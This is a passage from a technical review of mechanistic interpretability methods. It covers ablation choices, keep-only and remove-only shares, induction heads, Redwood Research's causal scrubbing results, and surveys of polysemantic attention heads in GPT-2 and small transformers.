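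The author concludes that the apparent link between the head and the feature came from using zeros instead of an average. But that average was taken over test prompts that all contained a repeated sequence, so it may have preserved a signal that repetition was present. An average over ordinary text could therefore give a result different from both. The author's result comes from one layer of one model.

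Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. On a separate arithmetic test, the drops were 60% and 55%. It is easier for the two methods to agree that a loss of performance is large than to agree on the exact share of a head's effect, which can change even if the ranking of heads does not.

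Resampling also matters because the replacement carries information from another text. If the replacement is independent of the original and equally disruptive, the squared logit error is about twice as large as under mean ablation, and the KL divergence would roughly double too. If the denominator doubled and the keep-only damage stayed the same, 76.9% would become 88%.

For head 10.7, the increase should be smaller. Its output on a weather report might suppress "rain", but "rain" already has a very low probability in the sentence about love and war, so lowering it further hardly affects the KL divergence. A head that raises the logits of words from the other text could affect it much more, because it could make an irrelevant word likely. Percentages from resampling methods such as causal scrubbing are therefore not directly comparable with the 76.9%.

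*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives a more extreme example. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that identifies which sport a famous athlete plays, and had tested it by mean-ablating the connections outside it. With resampling instead of mean ablation, the circuit's accuracy score fell to zero. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the original researchers wanted to locate only part of the computation.

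Another option is optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses to measure a component's importance. It replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the data used to choose it, so the change in loss includes less disruption from a badly chosen substitute. Because this change in loss is the denominator, a smaller change also lowers the effect explained if the keep-only damage stays the same.

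A percentage is therefore easier to interpret if researchers recalculate both its numerator and its denominator with several replacements. They also need to check that they have removed the output of the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tests a common coding mistake, setting part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed its heads together. The resulting estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

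## Removing only the hypothesised part

A keep-only ablation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce most of a head's effect, but not that the head needs the mechanism, because the rest of the head might produce much of the same effect. To test whether it does, a researcher deletes the mechanism, leaves the rest of the head alone and measures how much of the effect is lost.

For head 10.7, the remove-only version of CSPA would subtract the suppression that CSPA keeps and leave the rest of the head's output, including the output from the 95% of source tokens that CSPA discards.

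Dividing the damage by the damage from removing the whole head gives a share:

remove-only share = D_part / D_remove

D_part is the average damage from deleting only the mechanism. The keep-only share is the effect explained, 1 − D_keep / D_remove. If the effects of the head's two parts added up, this share would equal D_part / D_remove, but the two will often differ.

### Why the two shares can disagree

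Let a be the change that the mechanism makes to the logits, and b the change that the rest of the head makes. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared size, since it is about half the variance of the logit change. Leaving out the constant factor, the damage from removing the whole head is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 a·b

The last term, the overlap, is positive when the two parts tend to push the same logits in the same direction and negative when they tend to push them in opposite directions. A remove-only ablation does damage of |a|², and a keep-only ablation does damage of |b|². Neither amount includes the overlap, but the denominator of both shares does.

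Suppose the mechanism's squared effect is 9 and the remainder's is 4. The shares then depend on the overlap:

| | Overlap of 6 | No overlap | Overlap of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the whole head | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Damage from removing only the mechanism | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Damage from keeping only the mechanism | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove-only share | 47% | 69% | 129% |
| Keep-only share | 79% | 69% | 43% |

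When the overlap is positive, the mechanism looks more important in the keep-only test than in the deletion test. Keeping only the mechanism preserves most of the head's effect, but deleting it does less than half the damage of deleting the whole head, because the rest of the head still has an effect in the same direction. When the overlap is negative, deleting the mechanism does more damage than deleting the whole head, because the rest of the head has an opposite effect that the mechanism no longer offsets.

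The gap between the shares equals the overlap divided by the total. This gap is 32 percentage points in the first case and −86 in the last. Running both ablations therefore shows whether the two parts of the head reinforce or oppose each other. For a single figure, a researcher can take the midpoint, which splits the overlap equally between the two parts and gives 63% and 86% in these two cases.

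Knowing one share doesn't narrow down the other much. Head 10.7 has a keep-only share of 76.9%, which leaves an error about 48% as large as the head's full effect. Depending on the direction of that error, the remove-only share could be anywhere from 27% to 219%. It is probably below 76.9%, because CSPA keeps some of the head's suppression of related words, such as "loves" when the source token is "love", and deletes some of it. The kept and deleted parts therefore affect those words in the same direction.

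A low remove-only share is harder to interpret than a high one, because the mechanism may be unimportant or something else may have replaced it. The replacement could be the rest of the same head. If the researcher lets the change reach later layers, it could also be another head, as when head 11.10 compensates for head 10.7.

### Removing a position signal from five heads

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* applied this design to heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7 of GPT-2 Small, using OpenWebText. The researchers found these heads without using a narrow task. They predicted each head's output from its average attention to each type of token, then ranked all 144 heads by how much their real output differed from the prediction. All five were in the top seven. The prediction ignores word order, so heads that write information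 about position rank high.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer. The five heads write position information again, mostly in directions the original vectors do not use. For a given type of current token, position in the text explains 90% to 99% of the variation in each head's output.

Three of the heads do this in an unexpected way. They attend mainly to the start-of-text marker, which gives the same result vector every time. But their attention to it changes steadily with the current position, so the strength of their output does too.

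The researchers identified 20 dimensions that capture 88% of the variance in the heads' combined output and deleted the heads' output along those dimensions, leaving the original position vectors in place. This raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 for the same dimensions in other layer 1 heads and 0.0011 for 20 random dimensions. It also changed attention patterns in later heads, especially in layer 2, which suggests that those heads use the second position signal even though the first is still available.

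These numbers make the controls look stronger than they are. The other layer 1 heads write little along the chosen dimensions, so deleting that part of their output was almost bound to do little damage. The random control has a similar problem, because 20 random dimensions out of 768 contain on average only 2.6% of a vector's squared length. If damage is proportional to the squared length deleted, that difference alone would make deleting the position dimensions about 34 times as damaging as deleting the random ones, and the measured ratio was about 11.

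The position dimensions therefore matter in total, but the comparison doesn't show that they matter more than other output of the same size. A better control would remove an equally large part of the heads' output that carries other information.

The deletion set the output along the 20 dimensions to zero, which removed any constant part as well as the information about position. For the three heads that attend to the start marker, much of the output is a fixed vector whose strength varies, so the constant part could be large, and later layers may rely on it. Replacing the output along these dimensions with its average would remove the variation with position but keep the constant part, which would show how much of the 0.0117 comes from each.

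Loss rose most on tokens inside numbers and fell slightly on word continuations. The researchers concluded that the signal helps the model move forward through a sequence, such as to the next word or number, but does not help it assemble words from fragments. The lower loss on word continuations supports the claim about fragments, but the claim about sequences is less certain because digits may simply be easy to disrupt. Breaking down the random control by the same categories would test whether they are.

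The 0.0117 is an increase in loss, not a share of the heads' effect. The position signal's remove-only share would be 78% if removing all five heads entirely raised the loss by 0.015, but only 23% if it raised the loss by 0.050. The 0.0117 increase is slightly larger than the 0.0102 from removing head 10.7's direct effect, though the methods differ.

The finding may also be specific to older model designs. The researchers found no such group of heads in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, which encodes position by rotating the vectors that determine attention.

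### Mechanisms that don't match the boundaries of a head

In the position experiment, the mechanism was spread across parts of several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention to recent tokens was spread in the same way in their four-layer model. By the usual test, head 1.1 is the model's previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attend to that token.

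Bushnaq and colleagues deleted parts of the layer's query matrix one at a time. Deleting one part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any of the others had no distinguishable effect on average attention. These other deletions serve as a control, although the researchers measured the effect on attention rather than on loss.

Even this deletion removed more than one behaviour, because the same query part also combines with a part of the key matrix that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This combination directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. To isolate attention to recent tokens, the researchers removed only the contribution of this query part paired with one key part. Attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads, while the query part could still work with the punctuation part.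 A remove-only test needs to be this precise because deleting a shared part also damages other functions, and that damage would be wrongly counted as an effect of removing the hypothesised one.

A researcher can also remove what a head has learned about where to attend while still letting it write to the residual stream. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this for heads in a 14-million-parameter model that seemed to help resolve ambiguous words. The researchers reset the heads' query and key matrices to the values they had after the first training step and left the rest of each head trained. As controls, they did the same to two other heads in the same layer. This tests whether the model needs the heads' learned QK circuits to resolve ambiguous words, but that is a narrow task.

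Some mechanisms are spread so widely that testing individual heads could miss most of each one. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of every head to find two dimensions of the residual stream that matter for induction, the continuation of repeated sequences. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of the induction ability of six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This shows that induction needs these dimensions, but they may also serve other purposes. Every component can use the residual stream, so the deletion also removes anything else the model stores in them.

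### What removing whole heads can show

Many studies remove whole heads because they have a score for finding the heads but no exact description of the mechanism to delete. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* did this for induction heads and for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "fast" with "slow", function-vector heads help the model give the opposite of the next word.

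The researchers scored every head for both functions:

- **Induction.** They repeated sequences of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.
- **Function vector.** They took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output at the last token with its average from intact prompts for the same task. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over 29 tasks.

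The researchers compared three models that each apply 36 layers: a standard model, one that grew from four layers during training by repeatedly duplicating layers, and one that applies a block of eight layers twice. Each has 576 heads, counting a head in the repeated block once per use. The researchers mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured performance on 19 few-shot tasks and token loss on 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

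In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. On the web documents, with 51 heads (9%) removed, losing the function-vector heads did more damage early in the text, after the first few tokens, but this damage then levelled off. Damage from losing the induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard one.

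These results show that the heads matter on ordinary text and where in a document they matter most. The damage also grows with the length of the text, which we would expect from induction because a longer text contains more earlier sequences to continue. But the induction score comes from random tokens, and the ablation removes everything the selected heads do. If a head also tracks the topic of a document, losing that function could produce the same pattern.

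The two groups of heads may not be very distinct either. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found little overlap between the top 2% of heads on each score, but function-vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores and vice versa. They therefore excluded the top 2% of one type when removing the other. The 2026 study uses the same rule, which excludes only 11 heads from each ranking, so two groups of 51 heads could still share most of their members.

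The few-shot and web-text results also come from different interventions. For the web text, the researchers replaced a head's output at every position with an average over natural text. For the few-shot tasks, they replaced it only at the end of the prompt and during the answer, with an average over task prompts. A head that helps by processing the examples earlier in the prompt could therefore look unimportant in the few-shot test. Some of the difference between the two types of head may come from where the researchers intervened.

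The choice of score also affects the result. The researchers summarise a model's use of context as its average loss around position 50 minus its average loss around position 500. In all three models, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did. Suppose the two losses are 3.2 and 2.7, for a score of 0.5. An ablation that raises both by 0.3 makes the model worse at both positions but leaves the score at 0.5. One that raises the early loss by 0.3 and the later loss by 0.1 increases the score to 0.7, as if the model had become better at using context.

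This happens in practice. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning on a score of this kind. This may be because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation makes the model worse at using general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more. The loss at each position avoids this problem because it shows the damage directly.

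Removing random sets of heads gives a baseline for the damage that any ablation of the same size would do. The 2026 study used three random sets for the few-shot tasks and sixteen for the context score. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also matched the layers, removing as many random heads from each layer as induction heads. Matching the layers matters because removing heads can do more damage in some layers than in others, whatever the heads' function.

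Neither control separates induction from the other things the same heads do. A test that removes only induction would delete a head's attention to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and leave the rest unchanged. Its control would delete the same amount of attention to other tokens in the same heads.

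## Resampling what the hypothesis calls irrelevant: induction heads

The standard account of induction heads is more detailed than most labels. It states what the head does and where each of its inputs comes from, so researchers can test it one input at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for doing this and applied it to a two-layer model. The standard account recovered 35% of the heads' effect on loss, while a more complicated version recovered 86%.

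### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis is a claim about which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what each part represents. The researcher writes it as a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, and a map from each node of the explanation to a node of the model. Any part of the model without a counterpart in the explanation is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

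For example, a model might receive three numbers and predict whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that activation A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, activation B represents whether the second does, and activation C is irrelevant. If this is right, the researcher can make two kinds of replacement without changing the average loss. On the input (5, 6, 7), they can replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both, and they can replace C with its value on any input.

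The algorithm makes all such replacements together. It works back from the output to the input, choosing at random among the replacements the hypothesis permits at each node. A stronger hypothesis permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

In the induction experiments, the main hypotheses concern only which paths through the model matter, so testing them amounts to resampling ablation on all the other paths. The researchers paired each text with one other text, which supplied all the replacement values. They kept the same pairs throughout to reduce noise when comparing hypotheses.

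Redwood prefers resampling because "irrelevant" here means that a component carries no useful information about this particular text, and the model may still depend on the component having a normal output. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a backup component that takes over when the main component stops producing output. Replacing the main component's output with zero or an average can trigger the backup, which makes the main component look useless. An output from another text would not trigger the backup, so the damage to the model's performance would be visible.

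### The standard account as three claims

Suppose a text introduces "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the correct next token is "ley". According to the standard account, two heads predict it together. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from the first "ley" to the "urs" before it and records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "ley", to the output.

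An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention score, and the value determines what the head writes. The standard account makes a claim about each:

- The query at the second "urs" comes only from the embedding of "urs".
- The key at the first "ley" comes only from the previous-token head, and only from that head's attention to "urs".
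- The value at the first "ley" comes only from the embedding of "ley".

Redwood's model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The researchers used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the main previous-token head. They then separated the inputs to the induction heads so that, for example, the query could come from the real text while part of the key came from another text.

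The loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when both induction heads took their outputs from the other text. The difference, 0.053, is the effect to be explained. If the model has loss L under a hypothesis, the share of the loss recovered is

recovered = (0.213 − L) / 0.053

To test the claim about values, the researchers kept the original embedding but took the first layer's contribution to the value from the other text, which recovered 90%. The corresponding test for queries recovered only 51%. For keys, they kept what head 0.0 writes from the previous token but took its attention weights, and everything else that feeds into the key, from the other text. This recovered 79%.

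With all three restrictions, the score fell to 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The standard account therefore explains 0.019 of the 0.053 gap and leaves 0.034 unexplained.

The joint score is lower than any separate score because each separate test leaves the other two inputs intact. An induction head needs all three, since a good match doesn't help if the head then copies the wrong information. If each restriction weakens the head's useful output by its own factor, the scores should roughly multiply, and 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. For every later version of the hypothesis, the product of the separate scores is within two percentage points of the joint score.

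### Refining the account

The researchers then asked what useful information they were replacing, and let some of it back in.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Adds average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
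| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

The first change accounted for attention to the current token. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the token at their own position, which transforms its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to rely on the transformed version. The researchers therefore let every first-layer head contribute what it writes from the real current token and, for keys, from the real previous token. The attention weights still came from the other text. This raised the joint score from 35% to 62%, so much of what the standard account missed was routine processing of tokens it already included.

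Next, they let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. At "Mrs. Durs", both the current token "urs" and the "D" before it match the earlier text. Using both tokens gives stronger evidence that the sequence is repeating. The change brought the score to 76%, and no smaller selection of recent positions did nearly as well.

The third change dealt with heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, which often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attends to that token and all the earlier copies. In the first layer, copies of a token all have the same value, so the head writes the same thing as if it had attended only to its own position. But attention weights from another text put much of the attention on other tokens, because the copies are in different places. The researchers stopped replacing anything in these three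 heads or in head 0.0 when computing queries and keys, and the score rose to 91%.

That version says little about what the four heads do, which is a large concession in a layer of eight. To be more specific, the researchers split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into two terms:

actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + remainder

The researchers kept the simplified output from the real text and took the rest from the other text. The score for queries was still 97%, so treating these heads as if they attended only to the current token loses almost nothing. They made this change only for queries and went back to the three-token version for keys, which brought the joint score to 86%.

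The introduction to the detailed results gives 89% instead. This figure comes from a further hypothesis in an appendix; the last figure in both the main text and Redwood's summary is 86%. The extra hypothesis allows for cases where the previous-token head attends to something other than the previous token. For example, in "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers wrote rules for when this happens, covering certain quotation marks, "a" and "an", full stops and "to". They replaced the head's attention at a position only with attention from a text where the rules gave the same result.

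The 89% result is real, but the researchers describe the hypothesis they tested as "clearly somewhat wrong", since it treats all the exceptions alike. One sentence in the appendix also reports that the score for keys improved from 94% to 97%, but it went from 91% to 94%.

### Longer matches in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that induction depends on more than one matching token. A single token is often not enough to predict what comes next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "the", "San" and "New", which can each have several continuations within one text. If a page mentions San Francisco and San Diego, a head that matches only "San" can't predict which one comes next.

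*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured how attention in Mistral-7B depends on match length, using 100 2,048-token windows of prose. Averaged over all heads, a position following a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one following a one-token match, and a position following a three-token match received still more. In some of the heads that read from earlier matches, attention increased about tenfold between one-token and two-token matches. The classic one-token route accounted for less than 2% of attention on prose.

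The 2% is a share of attention across the whole model, so it doesn't mean that induction heads spend only 2% of their attention on induction, and it doesn't measure any effect on predictions. But the increase with match length, seen here in a much larger model, is what Redwood's three-token hypothesis predicts.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) offers an explanation for the gradual increase. It proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weigh evidence from matches of several lengths, with the scale of the attention weights controlling the balance. If each extra matching token adds s to the attention score, the softmax gives a two-token match eˢ times as much attention as a one-token match. This ratio is about 2.2 when s = 0.8, so shorter matches still count, but it rises to about 148 when s = 5, and the longest match dominates. The same circuit can therefore behave like strict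 copying or like an average over everything that followed similar contexts.

### A looser hypothesis scores higher

A hypothesis that treats nothing as irrelevant permits no replacements, so it always scores 100%. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The version that scores 91% leaves three heads unexplained, whereas the version that scores 86% specifies what they contribute to the queries.

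Causal scrubbing doesn't measure how specific a hypothesis is, so specificity can't be weighed against the score. Redwood's researchers say they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they leave the definition of specificity open. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a critique from March 2023, lists the lack of a measure among the method's failures. It also notes that the method can't distinguish between two hypotheses that describe different procedures but give the same answer on every input.

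The main induction hypotheses specify which tokens and heads supply the queries, keys and values, but not what the head does with them. If a hypothesis lets the query depend on three tokens, the query can be any function of those tokens, including one that has nothing to do with matching. The 86% is therefore evidence only about where the information comes from. The attention patterns make matching the obvious interpretation, but a test of the matching rule would have to restrict how the head combines that information.

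The same trade-off complicates a comparison of two tests on the two-name sentences. Variengien, a co-author of *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied causal scrubbing to the paper's circuit. In a strict test that preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the logit difference was 0.831, or 22% of the original. The paper's own mean-ablation test preserved 87%. Resampling probably accounts for some of the gap, but the strict test also examined more detailed claims about the paths between heads. The 22% figure was also very noisy, with a spread of 64 percentage points. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly.

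*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which should make circuits easier to isolate. The circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, and meeting even one of its two conditions was much harder than passing a mean-ablation test. The paper uses mean ablation instead and argues that this sacrifices little.

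### What the percentage can hide

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction because it can exceed 100% or fall below zero, just as a loss-based measure of the effect explained can.

Gains and losses can also cancel, as they do in the net score for head 10.7. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports false positives of this kind, in which a wrong hypothesis recovers the full loss. A commenter on that post asked whether averaging the absolute change in loss on each example would fix this. This would detect cancellation between examples, but not between two errors on the same example. The absolute score for head 10.7 was much lower than its net score, so the absolute figure for induction could be well below 86%.

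Redwood's researchers chose average loss because, they argue, a measure comparing every output would require an explanation to account for random noise in the model's behaviour as well as its performance. Average loss is suitable for studying why a model does well, but not for studying what a head does on every input.

The choice of which loss counts as 0% matters just as much. In a companion experiment, Redwood studied a small model that checks whether brackets balance. They set 0% at 4.30, the model's loss after shuffling the correct answers. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, leaving a loss of 1.22. But 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%.

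The researchers acknowledged in the comments that their scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess and that they should have included the comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and so is penalized heavily for its mistakes. Another commenter replied that such numbers would need extensive justification before anyone else cared about them.

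The induction experiments use a better starting point, because they measure only the loss that the two induction heads are responsible for. But some of the 0.053 could come from the resampled heads promoting words from the wrong text. Suppose that replacing the heads' outputs with averages gave a loss of 0.200 instead of 0.213. Measured from there, the standard account would recover only about 14%, much less than before, and the 86% version would recover about 81%.

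Redwood also describes how an incomplete hypothesis can score too well. If a model uses a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, other components may counteract it, as the negative name movers do in the two-name sentences. On texts where the rule works, those components only increase the loss, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can recover more loss than it should. To expose missing components, Redwood suggests letting an adversary add whichever details would change the hypothesis's score most.

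### What the low score refuted

Before publishing, Redwood asked some of the researchers behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess how much the standard account would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. That paper had rated its evidence as strongest for small attention-only models like Redwood's. The two results are compatible because the earlier evidence came mainly from removing whole heads, which shows that the heads matter but doesn't test how they choose where to attend.

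Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, went further in a later review, writing that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". He considered the work's main contribution to be its negative results about interpretability, which he said led the team to abandon such research a few months later. He thought few people adopted the method because it is awkward to implement, makes explanations look bad and serves a purpose that most of the field doesn't prioritise.

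A reply pointed to several successful uses of the method on very small models, including one on modular arithmetic where the original explanation held up well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still names the method as one of two popular approaches to checking whether an explanation is causally correct.

One of the researchers who first described induction heads disputed how others were using the result. In his view, the refinements show that the original description was imprecise, not that the heads do many unrelated things. He compared this to labeling a neuron a golden retriever detector and then finding that it responds to floppy ears in several breeds. The label is wrong, but the neuron still has one function. He added that his team had always expected some induction heads to match several tokens and had presented the one-token version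 as the minimal case. He also admitted that a software bug had led the team to misunderstand the heads in its own two-layer model. The person who had cited Redwood's results as evidence of other functions conceded the point.

The scores mostly support this reading, since two of the biggest improvements came from better descriptions of the tokens involved in a match. But they don't rule out other functions, because each refinement also lets through information that a head could use for something else. Redwood's researchers thought their induction heads probably did other things too. Telling the two possibilities apart would require sorting the heads' effects by what they promote, as well as tracing their inputs.

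### How much ordinary text the test covers

Redwood measured all these scores on OpenWebText, but only on predictions that follow certain tokens. The researchers chose the tokens by comparing two simple ways to predict the next word. One uses only how often token B follows token A in the whole corpus. The other adjusts that probability using the current text:

adjusted logit of B = log(P(B|A) / P(not B|A)) + βm − βn

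Here m is the number of earlier occurrences of A in the text that were followed by B, n is the number followed by something else, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. If B follows A 10% of the time in general, but followed it both times A appeared earlier in the current text, the adjustment with β = 1 raises the probability of B from 10% to 45%. The researchers put A on a whitelist if the adjustment lowered the average loss after A by more than a small threshold.

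The filter depends only on the last token before the prediction. It does not check whether that token appeared earlier in the text, or whether induction would give the right answer. The sample therefore includes cases where the heads should not perform induction. Redwood wanted these cases because it was also studying what determines when the model uses induction. These cases make the test much harder than one on repeated random tokens, where induction is always right.

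The test still leaves out the rest of the corpus, which is equivalent to making no claim about predictions after other tokens. Redwood's researchers report that the percentage recovered is lower when they include every token, but they give no figure. The 86% is therefore an upper estimate for the whole corpus.

The losses suggest that the selected predictions are unusual. If 0.160 is an average per selected prediction, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 85%, compared with roughly 5% for the much larger GPT-2 Small on ordinary text. A whitelist full of word fragments like "urs" could explain this, since few tokens can follow them. Alternatively, the average might include the unselected positions as zeros, which would lower the losses but not change the percentages of loss recovered.

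Induction could in principle apply to a large part of ordinary text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) identified every training token that a model could predict by finding the previous token earlier in the text and copying what followed it there. These made up 31.7% of the data, or 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens. But the count includes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict well without looking back, and it doesn't require the most recent match to be the right one. Induction probably improves the prediction for a much smaller share of tokens.

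*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found little sign of induction in the average behaviour of GPT-2 Small's induction heads. On natural text, average attention patterns predicted these heads' outputs well enough that they ranked in the bottom third of all heads for unexpected behaviour. Four of them showed the largest increases in unexpected behaviour of any head when the text was repeated. The paper's explanation is that natural text rarely contains the kind of repetition these heads respond to.

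A near-perfect result on repeated tokens can therefore occur alongside a small or poorly understood effect on other text. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 Small to identify a group of thirty heads that includes the induction heads, and replaced their outputs with averages. On 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, this removed 94.7% of the model's benefit from repetition, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. Wang measured loss on the Pile only to check for general damage, so the 94.7% applies only to random tokens.

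The researcher who defended the original account of induction heads had a similar worry about Redwood's choice of data. He said that in an early project at Anthropic, he had studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as data. He quickly found patterns and began to form a partial explanation, but it failed when he returned to the full range of training text. The components he had identified did other things there, and these were often their main functions. A Redwood researcher largely agreed that a narrow set of prompts may be no better for studying a real model than for training a toy one. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of OpenWebText, he thought the two-name task was far from central to what GPT-2 Small does.

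## Surveying attention patterns across a corpus

A survey can begin without a hypothesis, unlike causal scrubbing and the keep-only and remove-only tests. The researcher records what a head does over a large sample of ordinary text, then reads or classifies the results to look for patterns. This can reveal functions that nobody would have thought to test for, such as handling acronyms, which Gould and colleagues found while reading examples from a successor head. But a pattern in a head's attention doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on it, so a survey usually produces a list of functions without the size of each one's effect.

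### One head with several attention patterns

In 2023, researchers were studying how a four-layer attention-only model completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside functions. They noticed that head 1.4 attended to the last few tokens in one part of the prompt and acted as an induction head in another. To see what the head did elsewhere, they sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the training data and examined about 5 million rows of attention weights. Each row holds the weights from one position to all the positions it can attend to. A program assigned a row to a behaviour, or to a listed mix of behaviours, if that behaviour or mix accounted for at least 95% of the attention, and left the other rows as unknown.

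The head most often attended to a few previous tokens. The second largest group was rows where the head was inactive, with its attention on the markers at the start and end of a text, and the third was the unknown rows.

The unknown group was large partly because the program recognised so few patterns. When the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted none of these patterns. The researchers read examples and found that the head often attended from such a line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation. They believed this explained most of the unknown rows at these tokens, but they did not write a rule to count them. The threshold also enlarged the group, because a row with 90% of its attention on previous tokens and 10% on an unlisted target counted as unknown.

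The researchers then tested three behaviours on templates resembling code from the training data. They forced the head to attend only to the start-of-text marker, at one position at a time. The results below are for the position where each behaviour should occur.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct | Average probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
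| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Intervening at other positions made little difference. On the induction prompts, for example, it lowered the correct token's probability by less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the model uses all three behaviours on these prompts. But the researchers built the prompts so that each behaviour would largely determine the answer. Multiplying the measured effects by the survey frequencies would probably overstate the head's effect on ordinary text, where other components can often supply the same answer.

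### How many heads have more than one function?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, which approximates the layer's attention output as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction, and because the autoencoder's input places the outputs of the twelve heads side by side, the direction divides into twelve pieces. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

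h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σ_j ‖d(i, j)‖

where ‖d(i, k)‖ is the length of head k's piece. If one head's piece has length 3 and the other eleven have length 0.1 each, the first head's share is 73%.

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read the passages that activated them most. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had apparently unrelated features, which the researchers took as evidence that these heads perform at least two tasks.

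They checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets, which confirms that the head has both functions, though again on constructed prompts.

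The abstract gives the estimate as "at least 90%", but the main text gives "about 90%", which is easier to defend because the method can err in either direction. A head whose top ten features are related may have another function further down the list, while a single misleading feature is enough to disqualify a head that has only one function. Requiring all ten features to fit is strict. In random samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 80% on average. In the extreme case where the top ten contained uninterpretable features at the same rate and each one counted against the head, only about 11% of heads would pass (0.8¹⁰), even if every head had a single function.

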